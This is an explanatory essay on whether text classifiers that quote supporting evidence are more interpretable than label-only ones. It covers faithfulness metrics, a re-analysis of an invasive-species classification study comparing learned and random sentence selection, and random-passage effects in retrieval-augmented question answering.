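# Do Classifiers That Show Their Evidence Explain Themselves Better Than Classifiers That Give Only a Label?

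## Labels, evidence and what counts as an explanation

Text classification sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do this, as do programs that mark film reviews as positive or negative, check claims against an encyclopaedia, or decide whether a contract permits something. Many of these programs return only the category, while others also return a few sentences to support it. Neural networks now do most of this work, and they give no readable account of how they reach an output. Developers therefore show the supporting sentences in the hope that readers will understand the program better, or at least catch its mistakes. Whether that works depends partly on what "understand" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

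Here is an invented film review, four sentences long:

> *Saltlight* is a horror film set in a lighthouse. Its story never builds tension. The photography is handsome. Half the audience left before the end.

A label-only model returns one word, "negative", as its verdict on this review. An evidence-grounded classifier returns the same label and gives the sentence "Its story never builds any tension" as evidence.

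The longer output may not show why the classifier chose "negative". Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* that, in a widely used collection of film reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative verdict because horror films tend to get poorer ratings than other films. No expert would mark that word as evidence that a reviewer disliked something. So a classifier could reach its verdict on *Saltlight* from the genre and still display the complaint about tension.

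A label-only classifier returns only a label, however it was trained. Label-only training means training on verdicts without evidence annotation, the marks people make to show which sentences support a verdict. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on bare verdicts about contracts. When a later prompt also asked for word-for-word quotations, the model supplied them, so it was an evidence-grounded classifier in use despite its label-only training. Conversely, a developer can train a model on annotated sentences and then show users only the label. Comparing the two kinds of output therefore does not compare the two kinds of training. Nayakanti and colleagues also score verdicts and evidence separately, since a model can match the recorded verdict while citing the wrong clause.

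### Three ways of tying a verdict to evidence

A select-then-predict system has a selector, which receives the whole review and picks some of its text, and a predictor, which receives only the picked text and gives the verdict. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed a neural version in 2016 and trained both parts together from verdicts alone. Ordinary gradient training cannot handle the all-or-nothing choice of whether to pick a word, so they used a form of reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) that tends to give unstable results.

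In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) avoid the difficulty by training the parts separately. They train an ordinary classifier on whole documents and use it only to score each word for importance. They use the scores to select snippets, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring words, and then train a new classifier on the snippets alone. The importance scores may be quite wrong about the first classifier, but the central argument still holds because the new classifier receives only the snippet.

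If the predictor received only "Its story never builds any tension", then the word "horror" cannot have influenced it directly. But the word may have influenced the selector, which had the whole review. If the selector has learned to pass on harsh sentences from reviews of horror films and kind ones from reviews of comedies, genre determines the verdict through the choice of sentence. The design also doesn't ensure that the predictor interprets the snippet as a person would. The two parts can even learn to use meaningless words as a code for the verdict.

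Retrieve-then-verify starts from a claim, say "the reviewer disliked *Saltlight*", and a large collection of documents. A search component finds sentences that bear on the claim, and a verifier decides whether they support it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gave the approach its standard test bed, with 185,445 claims to check against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. The paper's own system retrieves the pages whose wording is closest to the claim, ranks the sentences on those pages by similarity to the claim, and passes the best ones to a model that labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Some claims need evidence from more than one page. To support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a system needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that identifies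 the county as the most populous.

This design guarantees that the evidence comes from the collection and that the verifier had access to it, but the search may have fetched a review of a different film. Even when the search succeeds, the verifier also receives the claim, whose wording can hint at the answer. A large language model can also draw on what it memorised in training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, illustrate the problem with the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. If the sentence establishing this is removed, the verifier should answer "not enough information", but a language model may still answer "supported" and cite an unrelated sentence. A correct verdict on the full text therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the evidence, the claim's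 wording or its training.

The remaining design is the simplest to build: a developer gives a language model the whole document and asks for a label and passages copied from the text. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) does this with a prompt that asks for the label in one field and the parts of the document that support it in another. A short program can then confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the document, but the format guarantees nothing more.

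Neither order of the two fields ensures that the verdict rests only on the quotation. If the verdict comes first, the model produces it before the quotation exists, and may be doing what researchers call post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer and then attaching a citation to it. If the quotation comes first, it can influence the verdict, but so can every other sentence in the review. With *x* for the document, *r* for the evidence and *y* for the verdict, select-then-predict takes its verdict from p(*y* | *r*), while a model that quotes first takes it from p(*y* | *x*, *r*). The second model still has access to *x*, so the word "horror" can affect its verdict even if the quotation leaves it out.

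Pruthi and colleagues trained a verdict-first system, in which the evidence component receives the verdict as one of its inputs. It can produce evidence for either label on request. Asked to support "positive", such a system might pick "The photography is handsome" out of the *Saltlight* review. Pruthi and colleagues count this as an advantage because a reader can compare the case for each label. It also shows that a supporting sentence proves little by itself, since most reviews contain something for both sides.

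### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers call evidence faithful if the model's verdict depended on it, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A quoted sentence cannot meet that standard, since at best it shows what the model used but not how. Researchers usually measure plausibility by overlap, counting how many of the displayed sentences human annotators also marked. In the *Saltlight* example, if the classifier relies on genre, the complaint about tension is plausible but unfaithful evidence, while the opening sentence about a horror film would be faithful but implausible.

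*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg regard convincing but unfaithful explanations as dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with plausible reasons that had no part in the prediction. The judge would then rely on those reasons when deciding on the defendant's liberty.

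A different idea of interpretability concerns the verdict and leaves the model's workings aside: can a reader check whether the verdict is correct? Pruthi and colleagues define evidence in exactly these terms, as information that lets a user quickly verify a prediction. Elbakian and Carton give an example from content moderation. A system removes a comment in which somebody uses a swear word to praise a barbecue restaurant. An explanation in the system's own words, that the comment contains a personal attack, sounds reasonable and gives the reader nothing to test. The quoted comment shows at once that it attacks nobody. They call this property external faithfulness, meaning what the correctness of the evidence tells a reader about the correctness of the verdict. Internal faithfulness is what the evidence tells a reader about the model. (In what follows "faithful" always has the internal sense.)

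To check a verdict, a reader also needs more than evidence they find agreeable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, studied language models that answer medical questions with quotations from clinical guidelines. They ask separately whether a quotation appears in the source and whether it supports every point of the statement beside it, since an exact quotation can support only half of a statement. If the verdict on *Saltlight* were "the reviewer and the audience both disliked it", the sentence about tension would be genuine and relevant, but a reader would still have no evidence about the audience. How much support is enough also depends partly on convention. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships.

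Finally, a reader may want to foresee what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a measurement. An observer (in their study, another language model) learns how a model answered one question and must guess its answer to a slightly different one. The observer guesses once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

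normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers guess right 80 per cent of the time unaided and 86 per cent with the explanation, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.30. A negative value means that the explanations mislead observers. Mayne and colleagues work with free-text explanations, but the same question applies to quotations. A reader who sees the complaint about tension would guess that changing "horror" to "comedy" would not change the verdict, and that guess could well be wrong for the genre-driven classifier.

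Mayne and colleagues present their score as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that someone who knows what a model bases its answers on should be able to predict them. This link between faithfulness and prediction is weaker when the explanation is only a quotation. A reader may know that the verdict depended on one sentence but have no idea how the model would treat a differently worded one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) places help with prediction under utility, which covers anything an explanation helps a person do, and treats utility, plausibility and faithfulness as properties to evaluate separately.

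### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To test whether a verdict depended on the evidence, researchers change the text that the model receives and record what happens to its output. The standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with evidence annotation. Both measures follow the probability that the model assigns to its own original verdict, right or wrong. Write p(*x*) for that probability when the model receives the whole document, p(*r*) when it receives only the evidence, and p(*x* \ *r*) when it receives the document with the evidence cut out. Then:

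sufficiency = p(*x*) − p(*r*)

comprehensiveness = p(*x*) − p(*x* \ *r*)

Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when only the evidence remains, so lower is better. Removing the evidence instead gives comprehensiveness, for which a larger fall is better. In an invented example, three classifiers each give the *Saltlight* review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and each displays the sentence about tension.

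| What drives the verdict | Whole review | Evidence only | Evidence removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint about tension | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| The word "horror" | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Either the complaint or the departing audience | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

All three classifiers would give a user identical output. The complaint-driven classifier loses almost nothing when it has only the evidence (0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02) and drops to near even odds without it (0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38). The genre-driven classifier shows the opposite pattern. For the classifier with two usable clues, the evidence is adequate alone, yet removing it changes little because the sentence about the audience supports the same prediction. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) describes this combination as evidence that stands up as a justification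 without being necessary to the prediction. The low comprehensiveness could mean that the classifier didn't use the displayed sentence. It could equally mean that the classifier displayed only one of its two reasons, in which case showing both sentences would raise the score.

Comprehensiveness can also fall below zero. If a classifier showed "The photography is handsome" as evidence for the label "negative", removing that sentence would probably raise the probability it assigns to that label. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives a comprehensiveness of −0.03.

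A sufficiency of 0.9 can be excellent or very poor depending on the paper, so readers need to check which way each scale runs. *Lost in Interpretation* treats higher sufficiency as better. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reverses the sufficiency score and counts negative differences as zero, which would turn the 0.02 in the table into 0.98 before any further scaling. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, uses the absolute size of the change, so a rise and a fall of the same size count equally. Some methods score the importance of every word without selecting any. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results. Removing any text may change a probability, so a score is most informative when compared with the score for the same amount of randomly chosen text.

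The tests have weaknesses too. Cutting up a document can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, and it can remove useful context, as Sun notes. In the fragment "Its story never builds any tension", for example, "its" no longer refers to anything. If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing film title or the model's poor handling of fragments. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a deeper assumption behind such tests, that each part of the text contributes independently of the others. The two-clue classifier in the table violates this assumption.

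In select-then-predict systems, the predictor only ever sees the selected text, so giving it that text directly cannot change the probability. Sufficiency is therefore zero by design and does not show whether the system works sensibly. Removing the selected text from the document makes the selector pick something else, so comprehensiveness partly measures what the selector finds on its second pass.

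### Explanation by construction, by test or by use

Jain and colleagues hold that a select-then-predict system explains itself by construction. DeYoung and colleagues likewise called such models inherently faithful in their benchmark and reported no sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) support building explanations in more generally, pointing out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that methods which explain a finished network from outside often fail to capture how it processes its input and often require a lot of computation. The argument from construction is hard to fault for the predictor. If a patient's name is absent from the selected text, an engineer can be certain that the predictor did not use it, which no deletion test can guarantee. But Ji and colleagues also warn that a separate component for explanations does not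 guarantee meaningful ones, because without further constraints its values may reflect spurious correlations.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified. They cite attention weights, numbers inside a network that set how strongly it draws on each word, which researchers had treated as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human approval as proof of faithfulness, since people who could judge how a model works would not need the explanation. Nor do they accept better decisions by users as proof. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights bear no relation to what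 the model used.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly concludes that a language model does not explain human choices just by predicting them accurately and giving a persuasive story about them. Requiring tests has a drawback, because the scores can be ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that no explanation will be perfectly faithful and call for judging faithfulness by degree, perhaps differently for different tasks or kinds of input.

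Pruthi and colleagues, like Elbakian and Carton, hold that a reader can benefit from evidence the model did not rely on. Elbakian and Carton concede that prompted quotations are unfaithful to the model's internal process, but study them anyway because a person reviewing a decision mostly wants to know whether the text supports it. This seems right for a single document. Anyone who doubts the label on *Saltlight* can read the sentence about tension and decide whether the label is correct, however the classifier reached it.

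A genre-driven classifier will pass this sort of check every time a horror film gets a bad review with a quotable complaint in it. A reader could approve a hundred such verdicts without learning how the classifier will treat an admiring review of a horror film. If that review contains one lukewarm sentence, the classifier may well quote it as evidence for a negative label, and a reader who sees only the quotation may agree. Someone judging one verdict with the document at hand can reasonably settle for evidence that is easy to check, but someone deciding whether to run the classifier on ten thousand documents that nobody will read needs to know what its verdicts depend on. For select-then-predict, that includes the selector, which the argument from construction leaves out.

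## Invasive-species papers: chosen sentences against random ones

A simple way to test a selector is to replace its sentences with the same number of random ones. If the verdicts are just as accurate, accuracy does not depend on careful selection. In *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) ran this comparison on scientific papers about invasive species. They shortened the input to make classification faster and more accurate, not to explain verdicts. But the dataset included evidence annotations, so they could also measure how closely each selector's choices matched those of human experts.

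The verdicts follow the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT), a standard from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) that grades the harm a species does outside its native range. "Minimal Concern" means negligible effects. "Minor" means that individual native plants or animals do worse but their populations don't decline. "Moderate" means that at least one native population declines. "Major" means that a native species disappears locally but could return if the invader were gone, and "Massive" means that the loss is irreversible. A sixth class, "Data Deficient", covers species that too little is known about. Assessors assign a class based on a publication and copy out the sentences that support their choice.

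Brinner and Zarrieß started from assessments citing about 800 publications and ended up with the full text of 436 papers on 120 species. The sentences the assessors had copied out often differed slightly from the extracted text, so Brinner and Zarrieß searched for most of the same words in the same order and used a language model to settle borderline cases. This produced 2,247 evidence sentences, or about five per paper. The assessors had copied out slightly fewer, 2,226, probably because converting the PDF files split some sentences in two.

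The training set contained 82 per cent of the species, the validation set 8 per cent and the test set 10 per cent. All papers on any given species went into the same set. Otherwise a classifier could have learned the usual grade for, say, the black rat and repeated it for every new paper about black rats.

### Five ways to choose 15 sentences

The main classifier is PubMedBERT, a small language model pretrained on biomedical text. It accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Brinner and Zarrieß split each full paper into chunks, often more than 15, and average the outputs into one prediction. In the other conditions, a selector picks 15 sentences, and they train and run a new PubMedBERT classifier on only those sentences. This is a select-then-predict design with separately trained parts, like that of Jain and colleagues.

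Four of the five selectors are also PubMedBERT models. Each scores a sentence, given the three sentences on either side of it and the name of the species under assessment. They differ in what they were trained to imitate.

The evidence selector learned from the assessors' marks. The LLM selector learned from grades given by Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta, which rated each sentence as not useful, slightly useful or highly useful for an EICAT assessment.

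The entropy and importance selectors learned from classifiers that Brinner and Zarrieß had already trained on full papers. To get the entropy scores, these classifiers labelled every sentence on its own. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the six classes:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If one class gets a probability of 0.90 and the other five get 0.02 each, the entropy is 0.70 bits. If all six get equal shares, it is 2.58 bits. Low entropy therefore means the sentence points strongly to one class, whether or not that class is correct. A sentence's importance score is the size of the change in the same classifiers' raw outputs for the whole paper when that sentence is removed. This resembles the comprehensiveness test, applied to one sentence at a time, while entropy is more like the sufficiency test.

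The random selector needs no training. It picks 15 sentences from each paper before a training run begins and keeps them throughout. Random text was already a familiar baseline. In *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022), one classifier received the opening of a long document plus randomly chosen sentences from it.

### Accuracy and agreement with experts

Brinner and Zarrieß report accuracy as F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of papers assigned to the class that belong to it with the share of the class's papers that were found. Macro F1 averages the six class scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools all the papers and is close to the share classified correctly. The PubMedBERT scores are averages over seven training runs.

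A separate measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), scores a selector's agreement with the assessors by how near the top it ranks the sentences they marked. In its usual form, a marked sentence at rank *i* contributes 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the total is divided by the best total possible. In an invented paper with 200 sentences, five of them marked, a selector that ranked the five at positions 2, 6, 12, 40 and 90 would have three of them in its top 15 and score 0.54. Shuffling the sentences would score about 0.30 on average, so that is roughly the baseline.

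Each condition also has a second version, in which the classifier gets a new draw of sentences every time a paper comes up in training. At test time, it classifies ten different draws from each paper and takes the majority label. The random selector draws from the whole paper, while the trained selectors draw only from their 30 highest-ranked sentences and are more likely to pick the higher-ranked ones.

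| Text given to the classifier | Agreement with experts (NDCG) | PubMedBERT, fixed sentences | PubMedBERT, ten draws | Llama, fixed sentences | Llama, ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | – | 0.425 | – | 0.272 | – |
| Evidence selector | 0.541 | 0.523 | 0.503 | 0.234 | 0.257 |
| LLM selector | 0.394 | 0.457 | 0.494 | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| Entropy selector | 0.362 | 0.453 | 0.475 | 0.322 | 0.358 |
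| Importance selector | 0.344 | 0.442 | 0.479 | 0.403 | 0.399 |
| Random selector | 0.299 | 0.441 | 0.496 | 0.265 | 0.356 |

(All columns after the first two give macro F1.)

With fixed sentences, PubMedBERT clearly does best on evidence chosen by the learned selector, scoring 0.523. It scores 0.441 on fifteen random sentences, slightly better than its 0.425 on the full paper. Allowing longer input doesn't help much, since ModernBERT, a newer model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once, reached only 0.433 on full papers.

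With ten draws and a vote, the evidence selector's lead in accuracy almost disappears (0.503 against 0.496). The rankings behind these scores are still very different, with an agreement of 0.541 for the evidence selector and 0.299 for the random one. A developer comparing only accuracy would have little reason to prefer either system. But a reader who asked for the evidence would get sentences about declining native species from the evidence selector, and a mixture from the random selector that might include soil types, statistical software and acknowledgements of field assistants.

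The argument that evidence is faithful by construction applies equally to random and learned evidence. Fixed random sentences are faithful in that sense, but they don't help a reader judge whether the species deserves its grade.

The entropy and importance selectors were trained on scores from the behaviour of real classifiers, but their agreement with the assessors is only a little above chance. The classifiers may have relied on sentences that no expert would quote, or the scores may have been mostly noise, since removing one sentence from a paper of several thousand words barely changes the output. Brinner and Zarrieß say that the low agreement raises doubts about these two methods.

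### More text, and different information

The ten-draw condition gives the random selector an advantage that no displayed explanation could have. In the invented 200-sentence paper, ten random draws of 15 would cover about 108 different sentences, over half the text. A single draw would include at least one of the five marked sentences about a third of the time, and all ten draws would miss all five only about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence selector draws only from its top 30 sentences, so the near tie is between a small pool of mostly relevant sentences and a much larger pool of mostly irrelevant ones.

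Aset of 108 sentences is too long to show a reader as the reason for a verdict, and showing one draw of 15 would be misleading because that draw produced only one of ten votes. The fixed condition is therefore the better comparison for explanations short enough to display, and learned evidence leads by 0.082 in that condition.

Fresh draws also change the training. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that a classifier trained on one kind of sentence learns only narrow relationships, while random draws force it to learn broader ones. The evidence selector was the only selector whose PubMedBERT score fell when they introduced fresh draws. This fits their suggestion, since the other selectors had less to lose from a wider choice of sentences. But they changed the training and the voting together, so it is unclear from the results how much each contributed.

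Random sentences may also carry indirect clues. A description of traps on a small island doesn't reveal what happened to the native birds, but studies of that kind may report severe harm more often than others. Dividing the data by species stops a classifier from memorising the grade of a particular rat species, but the classifier can still associate islands with extinctions, much as the word "horror" predicted bad film reviews. The experiments do not test for such clues.

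The species name complicates the comparison with full papers. Many papers discuss several species, but Brinner and Zarrieß withheld the name of the assessed species from the full-text PubMedBERT and ModernBERT classifiers so that they could not learn to associate names with grades. The classifiers therefore had no reliable way to identify which species' impact to grade. All the trained selectors received the name, but it could make a real difference only to the one trained on assessors' marks and the one trained on Llama's grades. Assessors mark sentences about one species, and Llama had the name when it graded sentences. The entropy and importance selectors were trained on scores from classifiers that never had the name.

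The evidence selector can drop sentences about the wrong species, so its choice gives the predictor information that the full-text classifier lacks. Brinner and Zarrieß consider this an important reason why selected sentences give better results than full papers. If they are right, some of the improvement from 0.425 to 0.523 comes from information about which species matters, and the gap would shrink if the full-text classifier had this information too. One could test this by replacing the species name in every paper with a neutral marker such as "the assessed species".

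The name can't be the whole explanation, though. The LLM selector also benefited from it but reached only 0.457 with fixed sentences, barely above the entropy selector. Ten random draws reached 0.496 with no filter for species.

### A test set of about 30 papers

Brinner and Zarrieß do not state how many papers are in the test set, but their scores allow an estimate. All eleven of Llama's micro F1 scores are multiples of 1/59, from 14/59 to 26/59, which at first suggests 59 papers. However, every numerator is even, and that would be a strange coincidence with 59 papers. The formula for micro F1 offers a better explanation:

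micro F1 = 2 × correct verdicts / (verdicts given + correct labels on record)

The numerator is always even, so the two numbers in the denominator probably add up to 59, as they would with 29 papers if one had two recorded labels. The PubMedBERT averages fit the same pattern over seven runs. So the test set probably holds 29 or 30 papers, on about a dozen species.

The differences in micro F1 look much smaller when converted back into numbers of papers. The figures below are averages per run, assuming the estimate is right.

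| PubMedBERT condition | Micro F1 | Correct verdicts per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 0.446 | 13.1 |
| Fixed random sentences | 0.450 | 13.3 |
| Fixed learned evidence (evidence selector) | 0.538 | 15.9 |
| Ten random draws | 0.499 | 14.7 |
| Ten draws from the evidence selector | 0.508 | 15.0 |

The near tie is a difference of two correct verdicts across all seven runs, 105 against 103. Fixed learned evidence clearly beats fixed random sentences, but by fewer than three papers per run. With each selector in its better condition, the evidence selector leads by about one paper per run.

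Macro F1 is even more sensitive to single papers. If a class has only one paper in the test set, labelling it correctly can raise that class's F1 from 0 to 1 and that run's macro F1 by 0.17. This change in one run would move the seven-run average by 0.024, over three times the gap between 0.503 and 0.496.

Seven runs reduce the noise from training but not from having so few papers, because every run uses the same ones. If a classifier gets 15 of 30 papers right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 33 to 67 per cent. Comparing two classifiers on the same papers is more precise, but showing that they are equally good would take an equivalence test and far more papers.

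*Enhancing Domain-Specific Encoder Models with LLM-Generated Data* (Brinner, Al Mustafa and Zarrieß, 2025), a later paper by the same group, adopted random sentences as the standard input for this task and took 20 draws per paper instead of ten. PubMedBERT then reached a macro F1 of 0.509, slightly above the evidence selector's 0.503 with ten draws. Some training runs collapsed, often giving every paper the same class, and Brinner and colleagues repeated those runs. Given this instability, a difference of 0.007 between two scores is very weak evidence that the higher-scoring method is better.

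Larger experiments on news articles suggest that random sentences can come close to chosen ones when there are enough of them. In *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach*, Kokate, Sarnaik and colleagues (2025) sorted Marathi news articles by topic, using 20,425 for training and 2,550 for testing. Their selector gives higher ranks to sentences containing words that are rare in the rest of the article. With one sentence per article, accuracy was 90.35 per cent for the top-ranked sentence and 75.76 per cent for a random one. With five sentences, the scores were 94.19 and 92.70 per cent, compared with 94.71 for full articles. The gap had shrunk to 1.49 percentage points, which is still 38 test articles. News topics are easier to identify than ecological damage, since almost any sentence in a cricket report suggests that the topic is sport.

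### Retrained classifiers and a fixed one

Brinner and Zarrieß trained a new PubMedBERT classifier for every sentence selector. A tie between a classifier trained on learned evidence and one trained on random sentences shows that a model can learn the task without carefully chosen sentences. But the first classifier might still depend heavily on statements about native populations and do very badly on random sentences, while the second has learned to use scattered clues. Testing this would require keeping one trained classifier, swapping its sentences and counting how many predictions change. Brinner and Zarrieß did not run that test on PubMedBERT.

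In *Efficient Zero-Shot Long Document Classification by Reducing Context Through Sentence Ranking*, Kokate, Sarnaik and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier on news articles. They had trained it only on headlines and did not retrain it for the different selections of sentences. With five sentences per article, it scored 79.84 per cent on ranked sentences and 74.13 per cent on random ones. This gap of 5.7 points is almost four times the gap for retrained classifiers with the same number of sentences, as one would expect if retraining helps a classifier adapt to poor selections. Part of the difference may come from the headlines, which could leave a classifier poorly prepared for ordinary prose. When the classifier was given half of each article, the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 79.56 and 79.50 per cent.

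Question-answering models can also adapt to unhelpful text. In *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025), a model trained with three random documents per question averaged 43.76 across four sets of questions. Training with one random document and two that contained the answer gave an average of 42.46, so helpful documents were evidently not necessary for successful training.

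Brinner and Zarrieß's test of Llama 3.1 8B comes closer to the missing experiment on invasive species, because they did not train the model on the papers. The model received the species name, the official class definitions and either a full paper or a selection from it, then wrote a one-sentence summary and a verdict. If there were 29 or 30 test papers, as estimated, it classified 11 correctly from the full text. With fixed selections, it classified 7 correctly using the evidence selector, 8 using the LLM selector, 10 using random sentences, 11 using entropy and 13 using importance.

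So the choice of sentences affected Llama's verdicts, but the sentences closest to what an expert would quote produced the fewest correct ones. Brinner and Zarrieß found that Llama rarely chose "Data Deficient", "Minimal Concern" or "Minor" with the evidence selector. They think a concentrated list of harmful effects pushed the model towards higher grades than it would have given after reading the whole paper. PubMedBERT did not have this problem because it had trained on such lists and could learn which grade usually went with them.

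This is a problem for anyone who expects good evidence to be convincing on its own. Fifteen relevant sentences can leave out the context that makes an effect look small, such as a statement that the damage was limited to a few plots. A classifier that shows only the most striking findings might mislead its readers in the same way, though Brinner and Zarrieß did not test people.

Llama did best with the importance selector, both with fixed sentences and with ten draws, even though that selector agreed with the assessors only slightly more than chance. Brinner and Zarrieß take this as a sign that the selector found the sentences that really contribute to a correct classification. They may be right, but its lead over random sentences was three papers with fixed sentences and just one with ten draws. These totals also don't show how much the model's individual verdicts depended on its input,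 since two selections could each lead to ten correct verdicts on largely different papers.

### Random documents in question answering

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that random text could improve a language model's answers. The paper studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents and a language model answers a question from them. The questions came from Google searches, and the documents were 21 million passages of 100 words, nearly all cut from Wikipedia. In one set of experiments, the researchers always supplied the passage containing the answer and varied the text that accompanied it.

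Passages on the same subject that lacked the answer lowered accuracy sharply. A single one reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 0.564 to 0.428. Random passages could raise accuracy if they came first and the answer passage stayed next to the question. With 14 of them, Llama 2 rose to 0.586, and with four, another language model, MPT, rose from 0.215 to 0.293. A third model, Falcon, did worse with random passages. Llama 2 fell to 0.311 when four random passages stood between the answer passage and the question.

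Random passages also helped in a more realistic test, where the search component fetched four passages that might or might not contain the answer. Adding random passages until the prompt was full raised Llama 2's accuracy from 0.187 to 0.253, a relative gain of about 35 per cent, and strings of random words helped too. Cuconasu and colleagues found that random passages spread the model's attention much more evenly over the text, with about three times the entropy, but did not claim to have explained the effect.

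Their instructions to the model were unusually strict. It had to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or write "NO-RES" if no document contained one. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted wordings. The program cut off every output after 15 tokens, so a model that began with a polite introduction could run out of space before it reached the answer.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues repeated the experiments in *The Powerless Noise* (July 2026). Under the original conditions they got almost the same figures, with Llama 2 rising from 0.565 to 0.587. They then tested four newer models with the original instructions and the answer passage supplied. Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 all did best with no random passages. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 14.6 per cent with the answer passage alone to 68.7 per cent with 12 random passages added. With the answer passage alone,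 73.6 per cent of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, and nearly all of these were wrong. The random passages raised its accuracy by making such outputs less likely.

Changing one setting at a time showed how the apparent benefit of random passages arose. Mazuryk and colleagues first put the prompt into the chat format that the models had been trained on and raised the output limit to 100 tokens. Adding 14 random passages still raised Llama 2's score from 54.7 to 68.9 per cent, but when it was given only the passage containing the answer, about half of its wrong answers contained "NO-RES". When they also removed the "NO-RES" option and the five-token limit from the instructions, Llama 2 scored 81.3 per cent with the answer passage alone and 78.9 per cent with 14 random passages added. The other four models also did slightly worse with 14 random passages than with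 none.

The effect did not always vanish. Qwen2.5 still rose from 76.1 to 78.4 per cent with a different wording that asked for short answers and allowed the model to say it was unsure. The role of numerical precision is less clear than Mazuryk and colleagues suggest in their reproduction. Cuconasu and colleagues had used models compressed to 4 bits per number, and Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that this compression did not cause the effect. The 16-bit results support that conclusion for MPT, but in the same comparison Llama 2 fell from 0.609 to 0.536 with 14 random passages, so its small benefit disappeared at 16 bits.

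Mazuryk and colleagues tested the relaxed settings only with the answer passage supplied. They reproduced the gains from adding random passages to search results, including in the set-up behind the 35 per cent figure, only under the original restrictions. Prompt and output limits may well explain those gains too, but nobody has shown that they do.

The same kind of problem could affect Llama's verdicts on invasive species. Brinner and Zarrieß found that the results improved significantly when they asked for a summary before the verdict, and also when they told the model it was reading extracts and marked the gaps between them. They made the second change for selections but had no reason to make it for full papers. If small changes in wording change the results this much, some of the differences between selectors may reflect how well each selection suits the prompt.

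## Beer reviews: when selector and predictor rely on meaningless words

The invasive-species selectors finished training before the classifiers that used their sentences, so they received no feedback on how useful their choices were. With such feedback, a selector can learn to pick useful text without any evidence annotation, but it can also learn to signal the verdict to the predictor through words unrelated to that verdict. Much of the research on this problem uses reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers describe a beer and give separate star ratings for its appearance, smell, palate and taste.

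### Training the two parts together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, worked with about 1.5 million of these reviews. They rescaled the star ratings to run from 0 to 1 and gave the system no other guidance. The selector assigns each word a probability of selection. A random draw then settles each word, with *z*ₜ = 1 if word *t* is in and *z*ₜ = 0 if it is out. From the words that are in, the predictor outputs a rating. Each selection has a cost:

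cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term adds a penalty for every selected word. The λ₂ term adds a penalty for every point where a selection starts or stops, so one phrase gets a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words. The developer chooses both constants.

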